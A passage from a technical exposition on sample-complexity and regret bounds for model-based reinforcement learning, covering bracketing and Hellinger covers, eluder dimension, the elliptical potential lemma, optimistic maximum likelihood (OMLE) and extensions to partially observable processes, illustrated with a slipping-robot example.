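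The excess probability has a small cost. If u exceeds each model in its group by at most 1/n² in total over the next states, then replacing P by u raises the expected score, the average of √(P/P*), by at most 1/n. Over n transitions this adds at most 1. With N brackets, every model in the infinite class satisfies

Σ_i Hel²_i ≤ ½ [ L_n(P*) − L_n(P) ] + log(N/δ) + 1.

A threshold of β = 2 log(N/δ) + 2 then keeps P* in the version space and limits the total for every other member to β. The brackets must be fine enough for the largest number of transitions the learner will collect. Other proofs allow wider brackets but have larger constants. In the version that Wang and colleagues quote, the threshold is 7 log(N/δ) and the total is at most 28 log(N/δ).

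With finitely many next states, the bracketing number is closely related to the covering number, because adding ε to every probability of a representative in a sup-norm cover produces an upper function. This adds |S|ε in total, which explains why Wang and colleagues use brackets of width 1/(KH|S|). The construction fails for continuous states when the space is unbounded, because adding a constant to a density then adds infinite mass.

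The upper function can instead follow the shape of the densities. Suppose each model in the class predicts the robot's position along a corridor with a Gaussian distribution of known standard deviation σ and unknown mean. For all means in an interval of width w, the smallest upper function is a bell curve cut at its peak, with a flat section of width w inserted. Its mass is 1 + w/(σ√(2π)), so keeping the excess to 1/n² requires a w of about 2.5σ/n². The number of brackets therefore grows in proportion to 1/σ. In the limit of deterministic predictions, no finite number of brackets is enough, because two deterministic predictions even a millimetre apart have a TV distance of 1.

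**Bounded density ratios.** The alternative is to assume that the probabilities any two models in the class give to the same next state differ by at most a constant factor B. The slip class satisfies this with B = 99 if its success probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.99. Under this assumption, replacing a model by its representative changes the expected log-likelihood of a transition by at most B times the L1 distance between them. With an L1 tolerance of 1/(nB), the replacement changes the expected log-likelihood of all n transitions by at most 1. This bounds only the expectation for a single model, and a full proof also has to control the fluctuations in the observed data for all models together.

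The assumption also makes KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance comparable, since it implies KL ≤ 2(2 + log B) · Hel². The factor is about 13 for B = 99 and grows only logarithmically in B, so even a large B is acceptable. But some ordinary classes have no finite B. For example, the density ratio of two Gaussians with different means is unbounded in the tails, although the class can still be covered well by brackets.

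**Hellinger covers.** Measuring the cover in Hellinger distance solves the problem by placing representatives more densely near probability zero. A model is within Hellinger distance 0.01 of one that never slips only if its slip probability is below about 0.0002. Near one half, two models' slip probabilities can differ by 0.014 and the models will still be that close.

The learner then runs maximum likelihood on the representatives alone. P* may not be one of them, but it has a representative P̄ within Hellinger distance ε at every state-action pair. The distributions of n transitions under P* and P̄ differ by at most ε√(2n) in total variation, even when the learner chooses its actions adaptively. Setting ε = δ/√(2n) makes this difference at most δ, so no statistical test could reliably tell which of the two produced the data. The finite-class proof can therefore treat P̄ as the true model,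 with the failure probability rising from δ to 2δ. The drawback is that the algorithm has to search a list of representatives, whereas a bracketing argument applies to the original class, with its continuous parameters.

This kind of estimator fits the framework of *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, which turns any supervised estimation algorithm into an online decision-making algorithm. The paper's regret bound matches its lower bound up to a term for the estimator's performance, and the size of the model class affects the regret bound through that term.

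### How large the logarithm is

For tables of next-state probabilities, rounding each of the |S|²|A| entries up to a multiple of r gives an upper function and leaves about 1/r possible values per entry, so the log bracketing number is of order |S|²|A| log(1/r). If the transition rule may change from step to step, there are H times as many entries. Hidden states add more parameters. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* rounds up the parameters of a process in which the learner sees one of O observations instead of the state, and counts H(|S|²|A| + |S|O) + |S| parameters. If the robot saw one of four sensor readings instead of its cell, the class would have 3,530 parameters instead of 400.

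Structure can greatly reduce the number of table entries needed to specify a model. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies factored processes, in which the state is a list of variables and each one depends on only a few variables in the previous state. For example, in a panel of twenty on/off lamps, each lamp's next state might depend only on its own state and that of one neighbour. For each action, the model then needs 8 table entries per lamp, or 160 for the whole panel. If every lamp could depend on all twenty, the panel would need about 42 million.

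The same counting works for any smooth class with p parameters. If the parameters lie in a bounded region and the probabilities change at a limited rate as the parameters move, a grid of parameter values gives a log bracketing number of order p log(1/ε) at tolerance ε. A higher rate of change adds a term to the logarithm, and that term is multiplied by p. For neural networks with millions of parameters, the resulting count is very large.

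The table shows how many transitions the theorem requires for a root-mean-square TV error of at most 0.1 on the visited pairs, with δ = 0.01. For infinite classes, the tolerance depends on n, so the log size is its value at the required n.

| Model class | Log of the number of models or brackets | Transitions required |
|---|---|---|
| Slip class with 101 models | 4.6 | 3,700 |
| One million arbitrary models | 13.8 | 7,400 |
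| Any slip probability from 0 to 1 | 18.3 | 9,600 |
| Gaussian with unknown mean, in a range of 100σ | 22.3 | 11,200 |
| All tables for the ten-cell floor | 13,300 | 5.3 million |

Replacing the 101 slip probabilities with a continuum increases the number of transitions required by less than a factor of three. The table class requires far more, although most of its 5.3 million is an artefact of the method. Estimating each row by its observed frequencies takes on the order of |S|/ε² visits for a TV error of ε. Here that means 1,000 visits per row, or 40,000 transitions if they are spread evenly over the forty rows. The theorem's bound depends on |S|, |A| and ε in the same way, but has an extra factor of 4 and a logarithmic factor of about 33.

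Part of the excess comes from using one very fine tolerance for the entire class, even though a coarse bracket would rule out very inaccurate models. Chaining instead combines covers at many tolerances. Wang and colleagues attribute the log H factor in their bounds for infinite classes to the single tolerance, and conjecture that techniques such as chaining would remove it.

### Estimating total variation without likelihood

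A learner can also estimate total variation directly. Total variation is the largest gap, over all functions f with values between 0 and 1, between the model's expectation of f and the true expectation. The learner can compute the first expectation from the model and estimate the second by averaging f over the recorded transitions. This suggests searching for the f with the largest gap and discarding the model if that gap is too big.

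If the search covers all bounded functions, it rejects every model, including the true one, P*. Suppose the robot's state is a camera image, so that no state ever occurs twice, and let f be 1 on the recorded transitions and 0 on all others. The average of f over the data is 1, but its expectation under any model with many possible images is close to 0, so the gap is nearly 1 even for P*. More data does not help, because f can always be chosen to fit the larger dataset. Sun and colleagues point out that the bounded functions are not a Glivenko–Cantelli class, meaning that sample averages do not converge to expectations uniformly over them.

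Their solution adapts an estimator that Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi developed for density estimation from an idea of Henry Scheffé. For any two models P and P′, the function with the largest gap equals 1 on the next states to which P gives a higher probability than P′ does, and 0 elsewhere, so it is known before any data arrive. The learner lists this function for every pair of models in M. By realizability, the list contains the function for P and the true model P*, so the largest gap on the list equals the TV distance between them. The list is finite and does not depend on the data, so sample averages are accurate for all its functions simultaneously. For the slip class, the list reduces to two functions, "the robot moved" and "the robot stayed", and the test amounts to comparing success rates.

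Sun and colleagues construct up to 2|M|³H functions. Their construction also covers distances defined by other families of test functions, for which the best function can depend on the distribution of states and therefore on the policy that gathered the data. The number of trajectories depends on log|M|, since cubing |M| only triples its logarithm, and not on the size of the original family of test functions, which can be infinite. Their paper defines total variation without the factor ½, so its values are twice those used here.

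For total variation alone, |M|² test functions are enough, because the best function for a pair of models is the same for every distribution of states. With a million models, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 transitions, a learner that keeps every model passing all the tests limits the sum of TV errors to about 810, close to the 858 from likelihood. But the likelihood bound allows a surviving model to be completely wrong, with a TV error of 1, on at most 73 transitions, however many the learner collects, while the test bound allows about 810 out of 10,000, and this number grows like √n with the number of transitions n.

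Near-zero probabilities cause no trouble for the tests, because replacing a model by one within ε in total variation changes the expectation of any test function by at most ε. An ordinary cover in total variation is therefore enough. The tests are also less sensitive to a small failure of realizability. If a model in the class has a TV error of 0.001 but gives some possible event a probability of zero, a single such event eliminates it from a likelihood comparison but hardly changes its test results. However, the tests take far more computation. For a million models, a likelihood comparison requires a million log-likelihoods, while the tests require about a trillion test functions, and the learner has to check each surviving model against all of them.

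## Carrying accuracy from past policies to a new one

After k − 1 episodes, the likelihood bound limits the errors of the chosen model P_k at the state-action pairs that earlier policies visited. The simulation lemma uses the model's errors at the pairs that π_k will visit, which may be different. Suppose the robot has taken the direct route a thousand times, so it has plenty of data on moving along the bottom row but none on moving up from the starting corner. If the learner uses the table class, its version space still contains a table in which moving up from that corner leads straight to the goal. This table fits the data as well as the true one and predicts a value of 1, so an optimistic learner favours it.

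Decoupling addresses this mismatch by limiting how often P_k can be completely wrong about the states π_k visits, though it doesn't rule this out in any particular episode.

Here z is a state-action pair, and a model's error at z is the TV distance between its next-state distribution at z and the true one. With β = 2 log(|M|/δ), the squared errors of any model in the version space sum to at most 2β over all recorded transitions.

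### Why a small class is not enough

In a simple example of the combination locks that make the factor d necessary, an agent makes twenty choices in a row, each among four actions. The state is the list of choices so far, so the states form a tree. One secret list among the 4^20 complete lists leads to a prize state, which pays a reward of 1 in a final step. Every other complete list leads to an empty state that pays nothing. The class M contains one model for each possible secret list, or about 1.1 × 10^12 models, but log|M| is only 27.7.

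Each episode tests one list. A failure rules out only the model with that secret, so after a million failures every remaining model still has zero error on every recorded transition. The optimistic learner picks one of these models and follows it to the predicted prize. If the model is wrong, its error is 1 at the last choice on the route, and the learner finds nothing. If the secret is random, the search takes about 5.5 × 10^11 episodes on average, and no algorithm can do better. Without the factor d, the regret theorem would guarantee a policy within 0.1 of optimal after about a million episodes.

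Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a learner can guarantee when it knows only that the environment is one of N arbitrary candidates. Observations and rewards may depend on the entire history, rewards are discounted by γ, and sample complexity is the number of time steps at which the learner's policy is not ε-optimal. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs

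N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

such steps. This is linear in N, whereas likelihood fitting pays only log N. They also proved that the linear dependence is unavoidable. Their hard class has N environments with four states and N actions, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest.

The algorithm looks for a policy whose value differs by more than ε/4 between two surviving models. It runs that policy for roughly one effective horizon and compares the return with both models' predictions. If no such policy exists, acting on any surviving model is safe. Each test provides evidence against at least one of the two models, but in the worst case it provides no evidence about the others.

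Lattimore and colleagues point out that their bound is very weak for ordinary finite environments. A natural cover of the transition tables has a size exponential in the number of states, but the true sample complexity is at most quadratic in the number of states, because data about one state's transitions give information about a large part of the class at once. A useful bound therefore has to account for how much one observation reveals about the rest of the class.

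### Counting visits in a table

In the table class, only visits to z itself limit the error there. If the robot has visited z n times, each visit contributes the same squared error to the total of 2β, so

error at z ≤ √(2β/n).

The error is also never more than 1. Now add up the errors at all the pairs the learner visits, assuming for the moment that it refits the model after every step. The first visit to a pair costs at most 1, and the visit after j earlier ones costs at most √(2β/j). Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, a pair with n(z) visits in total contributes at most 1 + 2√(2β·n(z)). There are |S||A| pairs, and their visits sum to KH, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

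Σ errors ≤ |S||A| + 2√(2β · |S||A| · KH).

The bound holds for any order of visits, so the learner cannot avoid this loss by changing how evenly it spreads them. The loss is largest when the visits are spread evenly.

The horizon appears here as √H, rather than the factor H in the typical theorem, because the data are pooled across steps. If the transition rule is the same at every step, a visit at step 2 helps with predictions at step 7. If the rule can change from step to step, there are H separate tables with H|S||A| pairs in total, and the square root becomes H√(2β · |S||A| · K).

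### Linear features and the elliptical potential

A tabular model with many states needs some way to generalise across them. Suppose every cell of a large floor is a known mixture of tile and carpet, and the robot's chance of a successful move is the average of its chances on pure tile and pure carpet, weighted by their shares. Let φ(z) be the vector (tile share, carpet share), and let θ be the vector of the model's errors in the two success probabilities. The error at z is then |θ · φ(z)|, so the two entries of θ determine the error for every cell, even on a floor with a million cells.

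The learner summarises its data in the matrix

Σ = λI + Σ_i φ(z_i) φ(z_i)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over past moves and λ > 0 is a small constant. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the geometry of this matrix gives

|θ · φ(z)| ≤ ‖φ(z)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ‖_Σ, where ‖φ‖²_{Σ⁻¹} = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ and ‖θ‖²_Σ = λ|θ|² + Σ_i (θ · φ(z_i))².

The last sum is the model's total squared error on past data, which is at most 2β. The remaining factor, ‖φ(z)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, measures how new the pair is. With λ = 1 and 100 earlier moves, all on pure tile, it is 0.10 for a tile cell, 0.50 for a half-carpet cell and 1 for a pure-carpet cell. After another 100 moves on half-carpet cells, the value for a pure-carpet cell falls to 0.22, although the robot has never driven on one.

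The elliptical potential lemma limits how much novelty a learner can meet. If the d-dimensional features have length at most 1, then over n moves

Σ_i min(1, ‖φ(z_i)‖²_{Σ_i⁻¹}) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ)),

where Σ_i is the matrix just before move i. The proof follows the determinant of the matrix. Adding a feature whose squared norm is w² multiplies the determinant by 1 + w², so its logarithm rises by at least half of min(1, w²). The determinant starts at λ^d. After n moves the trace is at most dλ + n, so the determinant is at most (λ + n/d)^d. The total rise is therefore at most d log(1 + n/(dλ)), and doubling it gives the lemma.

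For the mixed floor, with d = 2 and λ = 1, the squared norms over 80,000 moves sum to at most 42, regardless of the number of cells. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the summed errors to order √(β · d · n), up to a logarithmic factor.

Linear Markov decision processes have the same structure. Their transition probabilities are P(s′ | z) = ν_P(s′) · φ(z) for a known feature vector φ, so the learner only has to estimate ν_P. For any event, the difference between two models' probabilities is therefore linear in φ(z). TV is the largest such difference, so Ye and colleagues apply the argument to the event that attains it. A table is the special case in which φ(z) has a 1 in the position of z and zeros elsewhere, which gives d = |S||A| and a norm of 1/√(λ + n(z)).

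### The eluder dimension

Both proofs use the same two facts. Models that agree on past data also agree at a new pair unless the pair is novel, and a sequence can contain only a limited number of novel pairs. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy formalized this idea as the eluder dimension in 2013, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extended it to model-based learning.

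Ye and colleagues define the version for TV errors. A pair z is ε-dependent on a set Z of pairs if any two models in M whose squared TV distances over Z sum to at most ε² are also within ε of each other at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent of Z. (Their printed definition has "there exists", but their proof needs the condition to hold for any two models.) The TV-eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the pairs before it.

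The slip class has dimension 1, because the distance between two of its models is the same for every move. In the table class, models that agree on past data agree at every pair in that data, so no pair can occur twice in an independent sequence and the dimension is at most |S||A|. In the tree, the learner can test all lists but one without any result being predictable from the earlier ones, so the dimension is 4^20 − 1.

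If one of the two models being compared is always P*, as the regret proof allows, the dimension is at most the number of wrong models in M. Once a wrong model is off by more than ε at some pair, its accumulated error on past data is too large for it to make a later pair count toward the dimension. The tree example attains this bound. The linear dependence on N in the bound of Lattimore and colleagues is therefore the worst case of a decoupling constant that is usually far smaller.

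### Bounding the sum by sorting into bins

A finite eluder dimension d bounds the learner's total error through a pigeonhole argument. For a fixed ε, the argument uses only the state-action pairs where the chosen model's error exceeds ε. There are ⌈2β/ε²⌉ bins. Taken in order, each pair goes into the first bin whose current contents it is ε-independent of.

Every pair finds a bin. If a pair were dependent on all of them, the chosen model's squared errors would have to exceed ε² in each bin, because otherwise its error at the new pair could not exceed ε. The bins are disjoint parts of the past data, so the total would exceed 2β, which contradicts the likelihood bound. Each bin holds an independent sequence and so has at most d pairs. The number of errors above ε is therefore at most

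d · (2β/ε² + 1).

For the slip class with δ = 0.01, at most 3,688 moves can have an error above 0.1, no matter how long the robot runs.

To bound the sum, rank the errors from largest to smallest. If the m-th largest exceeds ε, then m is at most d(2β/ε² + 1). Solving for ε shows that the m-th largest error is at most √(2βd/(m − d)) when m > d. Charging the d largest errors at 1 each and adding up the rest gives, over n transitions,

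Σ errors ≤ d + 1 + 2√(2β · d · n),

where d is the dimension at scale 1/n and the extra 1 covers all errors smaller than 1/n. With d = |S||A| and n = KH, this is the bound for tables plus 1. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a short proof of this kind that works for any power of the errors, not only squares.

The learner refits its model only between episodes, so P_k doesn't use the data from episode k. In the tabular case, this delay has little effect on the regret bound. At most |S||A|(1 + log₂(KH)) episodes include a state-action pair that receives its first visit or more than doubles its count, and each of these episodes adds at most 1 to the regret. In all other episodes, the count before the episode is at least half the current one, so the error bounds grow by at most a factor of √2.

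General model classes have no counts to double, so *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) uses the accumulated error of each model instead. Its "New Eluder Pigeon Lemma" sets aside the episodes in which some model's accumulated error grows more than fourfold, and shows that there are at most O(d · log²(KH)) of them. Wang and colleagues use the same technique because the cruder analysis in earlier work would bring a power of H back into the bound.

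### Sums of errors and sums of squares

The definition by Ye and colleagues adds up squares. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* works with plain sums instead. For a class Ψ of functions g on state-action pairs, the ℓ_p eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every z_t has a function g in Ψ with

Σ_{i<t} |g(z_i)|^p ≤ ε′^p and |g(z_t)| > ε′.

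For the same functions and the same scale, the ℓ₁ dimension is never larger than the ℓ₂ dimension. If the absolute values of past errors sum to at most ε, their squares sum to at most ε², so every sequence that counts for ℓ₁ also counts for ℓ₂. The converse fails because two past errors of 0.6ε have squares that sum to 0.72ε², within the ℓ₂ limit, but absolute values that sum to 1.2ε, over the ℓ₁ limit.

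Wang and colleagues take Ψ to be the set of functions z ↦ Hel²(P*(· | z), P(· | z)), one for each model P. They use the plain sum of these functions because the likelihood proof bounds the sum of squared Hellinger distances. The ℓ₁ dimension of Ψ is at most its ℓ₂ dimension, which is at most |S||A| in the tabular case.

The ℓ₁ dimension offers a saving only in comparison with the ℓ₂ dimension of squared Hellinger distances. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *Eluder dimension* that the ℓ₂ dimension of any class at scale ε equals the ℓ₁ dimension of the squared functions at scale ε². The ℓ₁ dimension of squared Hellinger distances therefore equals the ℓ₂ dimension of plain Hellinger distances, once the scales match.

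It does give a more useful sum. With plain sums, the bin argument makes the m-th largest value shrink like 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the sum of 1/m grows only logarithmically. For functions with values up to 1 whose past sums never exceed β, the lemma in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* bounds the total over n points by

(d + 1) + d · β · log(1/ω) + nω,

where d is the ℓ₁ dimension at scale ω. Choosing ω = 1/n gives a total of order d · β · log n. The squared Hellinger errors at the pairs the learner goes on to visit therefore add up to little more than d times the bound on past data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality recovers the √n bound on TV errors from this, with a slightly worse logarithm, and the bounds that depend on variance start from the logarithmic total itself.

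For learners that cannot see the full state, Liu and colleagues state the condition for a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … instead of state-action pairs. The error at a policy is the TV distance between its trajectory distributions in the model and in reality. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, this distance bounds the value error without the simulation lemma.

The errors then become sums of many terms of the form |θ_i · x_j|, which the standard elliptical potential lemma does not cover. An earlier extension had a bound that grew with the number of terms, and hence with the number of possible observations, which made it vacuous for continuous sensors. Liu and colleagues proved a version whose bound does not depend on the number of terms. They note that a parallel analysis, using Hellinger distance and sums of squares, gives a sharper sample complexity but covers fewer problems because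 it needs a stronger condition.

### The information ratio

The eluder dimension describes a whole class in advance. Ye and colleagues also define a quantity for a single pair, the TV information ratio. Let M̄ be the model that currently fits best. The ratio at a new pair z is

I(z) = min{ 1, sup_M TV(M, M̄; z) / √( λ + Σ_i TV(M, M̄; z_i)² ) },

where TV(M, M̄; z) is the distance between the two models' next-state distributions at z and the sum runs over past data. The numerator is a candidate's disagreement with the best fit at the new pair, and the denominator is its accumulated disagreement on the data. Models in the version space have a bounded sum in the denominator, so a small ratio guarantees that they all make nearly the same prediction at z.

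The table gives the ratio for λ = 1 in three classes.

| Class and new pair | Past data | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slip class, any move | 10,000 moves anywhere | 0.01 |
| Table class, a familiar pair | 100 visits to that pair | 0.10 |
| Table class, an unvisited pair | any number of visits elsewhere | 1 |
| Hidden-prize tree, an untested list | a million failed lists | 1 |

In a linear Markov decision process, the ratio is at most min{1, ‖φ(z)‖_{Σ⁻¹}}. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the numerator by ‖φ(z)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ‖_Σ, and the denominator is at least ‖θ‖_Σ if λ is large enough to cover the regularising term, so ‖θ‖_Σ cancels. Algorithms for linear problems add the remaining feature norm to their value estimates as an exploration bonus. In the tabular case, this norm is the count bonus 1/√(λ + n(z)).

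Ye and colleagues prove that, over T episodes, the squared ratios at each step of the episode sum to at most the eluder dimension at scale √(λ/T), times logarithmic factors. Their proof groups the state-action pairs by error, so that errors within a group lie between ε and √2·ε, and then sorts each group into bins. A pair in bin j has a past squared error of at least (j − 1)ε², so its squared ratio is at most about 2/(j − 1). Each bin holds at most d pairs, where d is the eluder dimension, so each group contributes at most about 4d times a logarithm.

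The ratio does not involve P*, unlike the true error, so a learner can in principle compute it and use it to weight data, as Ye and colleagues do to resist corruption. It is hard to compute in practice because it includes a supremum over a complicated class. Ye and colleagues suggest approximating it by the spread among several models trained with different random seeds, and leave practical algorithms to future work.

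### How large the dimension can be

For linear Markov decision processes with d features, Ye and colleagues bound the TV-eluder dimension by 48d log(1 + 8d/ε²). Their bound for tables replaces d with |S||A|. At ε = 0.1, this gives about 20,000 for the robot's floor, while the ban on repeated pairs gives a bound of 40. Their bound is larger because the proof uses the elliptical potential lemma, which is unnecessary for a table.

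Nonlinear models can also have small eluder dimension. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* studies a combinatorial variant, the policy eluder dimension, and compares it with the sign rank, the smallest number of features with which linear classifiers can reproduce every function in a class. Some classes have a small policy eluder dimension but a large sign rank, so guarantees based on the eluder dimension cover problems that linear classifiers cannot represent with a small set of features.

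But the dimension can be very large even for mildly nonlinear classes. Foster and Rakhlin show that it is exponential for a single ReLU neuron, although a different algorithm can learn that class efficiently. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic models, in which the probability of an outcome is the sigmoid of a linear score with parameters of length up to S. The sigmoid is almost flat where the score is near −S, and the dimension grows exponentially with S when there are enough features. However, the constants in their theorem are so small that the lower bound exceeds the number of features only when S is in the hundreds, where the sigmoid gives probabilities far too small for a learner to observe.

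They localise the dimension by counting only independent sequences at scales between ε and a small upper limit σ. Once the surviving models are all close to the truth, logistic models behave almost linearly, and the localised dimension is of order d · log(1/ε) for fixed S. In their regret bound for logistic bandits, the exponential factor no longer multiplies the term that grows like √n, only one that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds n. These results cover bandits and a value-based reinforcement learning method, not likelihood-based model learning. Other measures, such as witness rank and coverability, do not compare models over arbitrary sequences of pairs.

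## The complete proof for optimistic maximum likelihood

Together, the likelihood bound, optimism, the simulation lemma and decoupling give a regret bound for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE). *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* introduced OMLE for a class of problems with hidden states. Liu and colleagues extended it to a much larger family that includes most of the fully observed problems that model-based methods were known to learn efficiently.

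### The algorithm

OMLE takes a model class M and a threshold β. It starts with no data and with the whole class as its version space, M_1 = M. Each round k = 1, …, K has four steps:

1. Among all models P in M_k and all policies π, find the pair (P_k, π_k) with the highest value V_P(π).
2. Derive a set of exploration policies from π_k. In a fully observed problem, this set can contain just π_k.
3. Run each exploration policy for one episode, and add the policy and its trajectory to the data.
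4. Let M_{k+1} be the set of models in M_k whose log-likelihood on all the data is within β of the highest in M.

After K rounds, the algorithm outputs the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_K. The search in step 1 is intractable in general, but the bounds cover only the number of episodes. The algorithm does not use the decoupling constant d, so it can be run without knowing d.

With the slip class and δ = 0.01, β is 18.4. The robot starts with the model in which moves never fail, and the first slip eliminates it. The model with success probability 0.99 typically takes about 23 episodes on the direct route to eliminate, and the one with 0.95 takes about 160. The chosen model's success probability therefore falls towards 0.9, but the policy remains the direct route, so the robot loses almost nothing while its model is still wrong.

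### The proof in six steps

The proof below assumes a fully observed problem with the same transition rule at every step. The model class M is finite and contains the true model P*, the total reward lies in [0, 1], and the learner explores with π_k itself. Let β = 2 log(|M|/δ), and let d be the TV-eluder dimension of M at scale 1/(KH).

**Step 1 (likelihood).** With probability at least 1 − δ, the likelihood inequality holds for every model after every transition. When this likelihood event occurs, P* belongs to every version space M_k, and the squared TV errors of P_k on all transitions from earlier episodes sum to at most 2β.

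**Step 2 (optimism).** On the likelihood event, (P*, π*) is always among the pairs the learner maximizes over, so V_{P_k}(π_k) is at least V*. This step needs no further probability event.

**Step 3: simulation.** Let S_k be the sum of the TV errors of P_k at the H state-action pairs that the learner visits in episode k. The simulation lemma gives

V* − V(π_k) ≤ E[S_k],

where the expectation is over the episode, given everything that happened before it.

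**Step 4: sampling.** Decoupling bounds the errors at the pairs the learner actually visited, while the simulation lemma contains their expectation. The learner chooses P_k and π_k before the episode starts, so the difference E[S_k] − S_k has mean zero given the past. Since S_k lies between 0 and H, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a concentration bound for such sequences, gives

Σ_k E[S_k] ≤ Σ_k S_k + H√(K log(1/δ)/2)

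with probability at least 1 − δ. Call this the sampling event.

**Step 5: decoupling.** The earlier argument with bins assumed that the learner refits after every transition, but P_k ignores the data from episode k. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* handles this delay, and in the present setting its argument amounts to adding H − 1 bins. The earlier pairs of the current episode can occupy at most H − 1 bins, so at least ⌈2β/ε²⌉ bins contain only data from earlier episodes, and the contradiction with the likelihood bound still follows. The number of errors above ε is then at most d(2β/ε² + H). Ranking the errors as before gives

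Σ_k S_k ≤ dH + 1 + 2√(2β · d · KH).

This step is deterministic once the likelihood event has occurred.

**Step 6: combination.** Both events occur with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and then

Regret(K) ≤ 4√(d · H · K · log(|M|/δ)) + H√(K log(1/δ)/2) + dH + 1.

For an infinite class, N brackets replace the |M| models and β becomes 2 log(N/δ) + 2.

The leading term has √H instead of the H in the typical theorem because the learner pools data across steps, as in the earlier count for tables. The sampling term does not depend on the model class. Because the errors are nonnegative, a sharper inequality can replace the sampling term with a multiple of H log(1/δ), but it also multiplies the leading term by about 1.6.

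For the slip class with H = 8 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 after about 220,000 episodes. The earlier estimate of 30,000 came from setting the constant to 1 and ignoring δ.

### From single transitions to whole trajectories

Liu and colleagues replace the three middle steps of this proof with a condition on whole trajectories. For a policy π and a model P, let D_π(P) be the TV distance between the distributions over complete trajectories that π produces under P and under P*. Their generalized eluder-type condition requires a number d and a function ξ with the following property. If, for every k up to K, the chosen model satisfies

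Σ_{t<k} Σ_{π∈Π_t} D_π(P_k)² ≤ Δ,

where Π_t is the set of exploration policies in round t, then

Σ_{k≤K} D_{π_k}(P_k) ≤ ξ(d, K, Δ, E),

where E is the largest number of exploration policies in any round. In words, if each chosen model predicts the results of all earlier exploration policies well, then the chosen models also predict the results of their own policies well, in total. In every problem that Liu and colleagues study, the leading term of ξ is of order √(d · Δ · E · K), up to logarithms.

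Their Theorem 3.2 then states that, if M contains P* and the condition holds, OMLE with β = c₁ log(T·N/δ) satisfies

Σ_k [ V* − V(π_k) ] ≤ H · ξ(d, K, c₂β, E)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here T = KE is the total number of episodes, N is the bracketing number at width 1/T, and c₁ and c₂ are numerical constants. The leading H comes from their reward scaling and disappears under the one used here.

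The proof is short. The likelihood bound for whole trajectories limits the sum of squared distances to order β for every model in the version space. Optimism works as before, and D_{π_k}(P_k) directly bounds the error in the value of π_k. The proof needs no sampling event, because D_π(P) depends on the policy and not on the path the learner took. Most of the difficulty is now in proving the condition, which has to be done separately for each kind of problem.

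The distance between trajectories can be much smaller than the sum of one-step errors. On the direct route, the robot arrives without slipping with probability 0.328 in the model with success probability 0.8, and 0.590 in reality. This event best separates the model from reality, so the trajectory distance is 0.263. The sum of one-step errors was 0.55, and the true gap in value is 0.122.

Converting a trajectory distance back into one-step errors can introduce a factor of 2H, because the expected TV error at each step is at most 2D_π(P) and these errors are summed over the H steps of an episode.

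Liu and colleagues also give a version of OMLE that needs no rewards. In each round, it runs the policy for which the trajectory predictions of two surviving models differ most. Under a slightly stronger condition, every model that survives to the end accurately predicts the trajectories of every policy, so a planner can use it for any reward function chosen later.

### Hidden states

The trajectory version extends the theory to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the learner sees only an observation that depends on the environment's hidden state. Suppose the robot sees one of four sensor readings instead of its cell. We can still compute the probability of the whole sequence of readings under each model by summing over all the paths the robot could have taken, and the likelihood argument uses only these probabilities.

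The next reading now depends on the entire history of readings and actions. A model's trajectory likelihood is a product of its predictions for each reading given that history, so the likelihood bound also holds reading by reading. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove that for a single candidate model the squared L1 errors of these predictions sum to at most

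4(L_n(P*) − L_n(P) + 2 log(1/δ)).

This is the fully observed inequality for one model, converted from squared Hellinger distance to squared L1 distance.

Decoupling is harder. Treating the history as the state makes the problem fully observed, but with four readings and four actions there are about a billion possible histories by step 8. Almost none of them recurs, so counting visits doesn't help. The trajectory condition can still hold if the predictions have a simpler structure.

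Liu and colleagues express that structure through a matrix for each step. Each row corresponds to a history, each column to a possible future, and each entry is the probability of their combined observations. In the robot's case, the matrix has a huge number of rows, but its rank is at most 10, the number of cells, because the past affects the future only through the current cell. When the matrices have rank r, the probabilities of r selected futures are enough to summarise any history. This summary is called a predictive state representation.

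Low rank is not enough, because the selected futures may be so nearly redundant that small errors in their probabilities cause large errors in other predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume a bound 1/γ on this amplification. Their guarantee is polynomial in r, 1/γ, A, H and the number of action sequences needed to test the selected futures, and does not depend on the number of possible observations. The exploration policies follow π_k up to some step, take a random action, and then carry out one of the test sequences.

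The guarantee covers several families of POMDPs:

- In observable POMDPs, different distributions over hidden states lead to noticeably different distributions over the next m observations. The observations can be continuous, for instance readings with Gaussian noise.
- In decodable POMDPs, the last m observations and actions determine the hidden state.
- In some POMDPs, the learner knows a few action sequences that between them distinguish the hidden states. These sequences can be long, whereas the bounds for the other two families grow like a power of A^m.

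A broader condition in the same paper also covers fully observed problems such as factored processes, and some problems whose matrices have rank exponential in the problem size.

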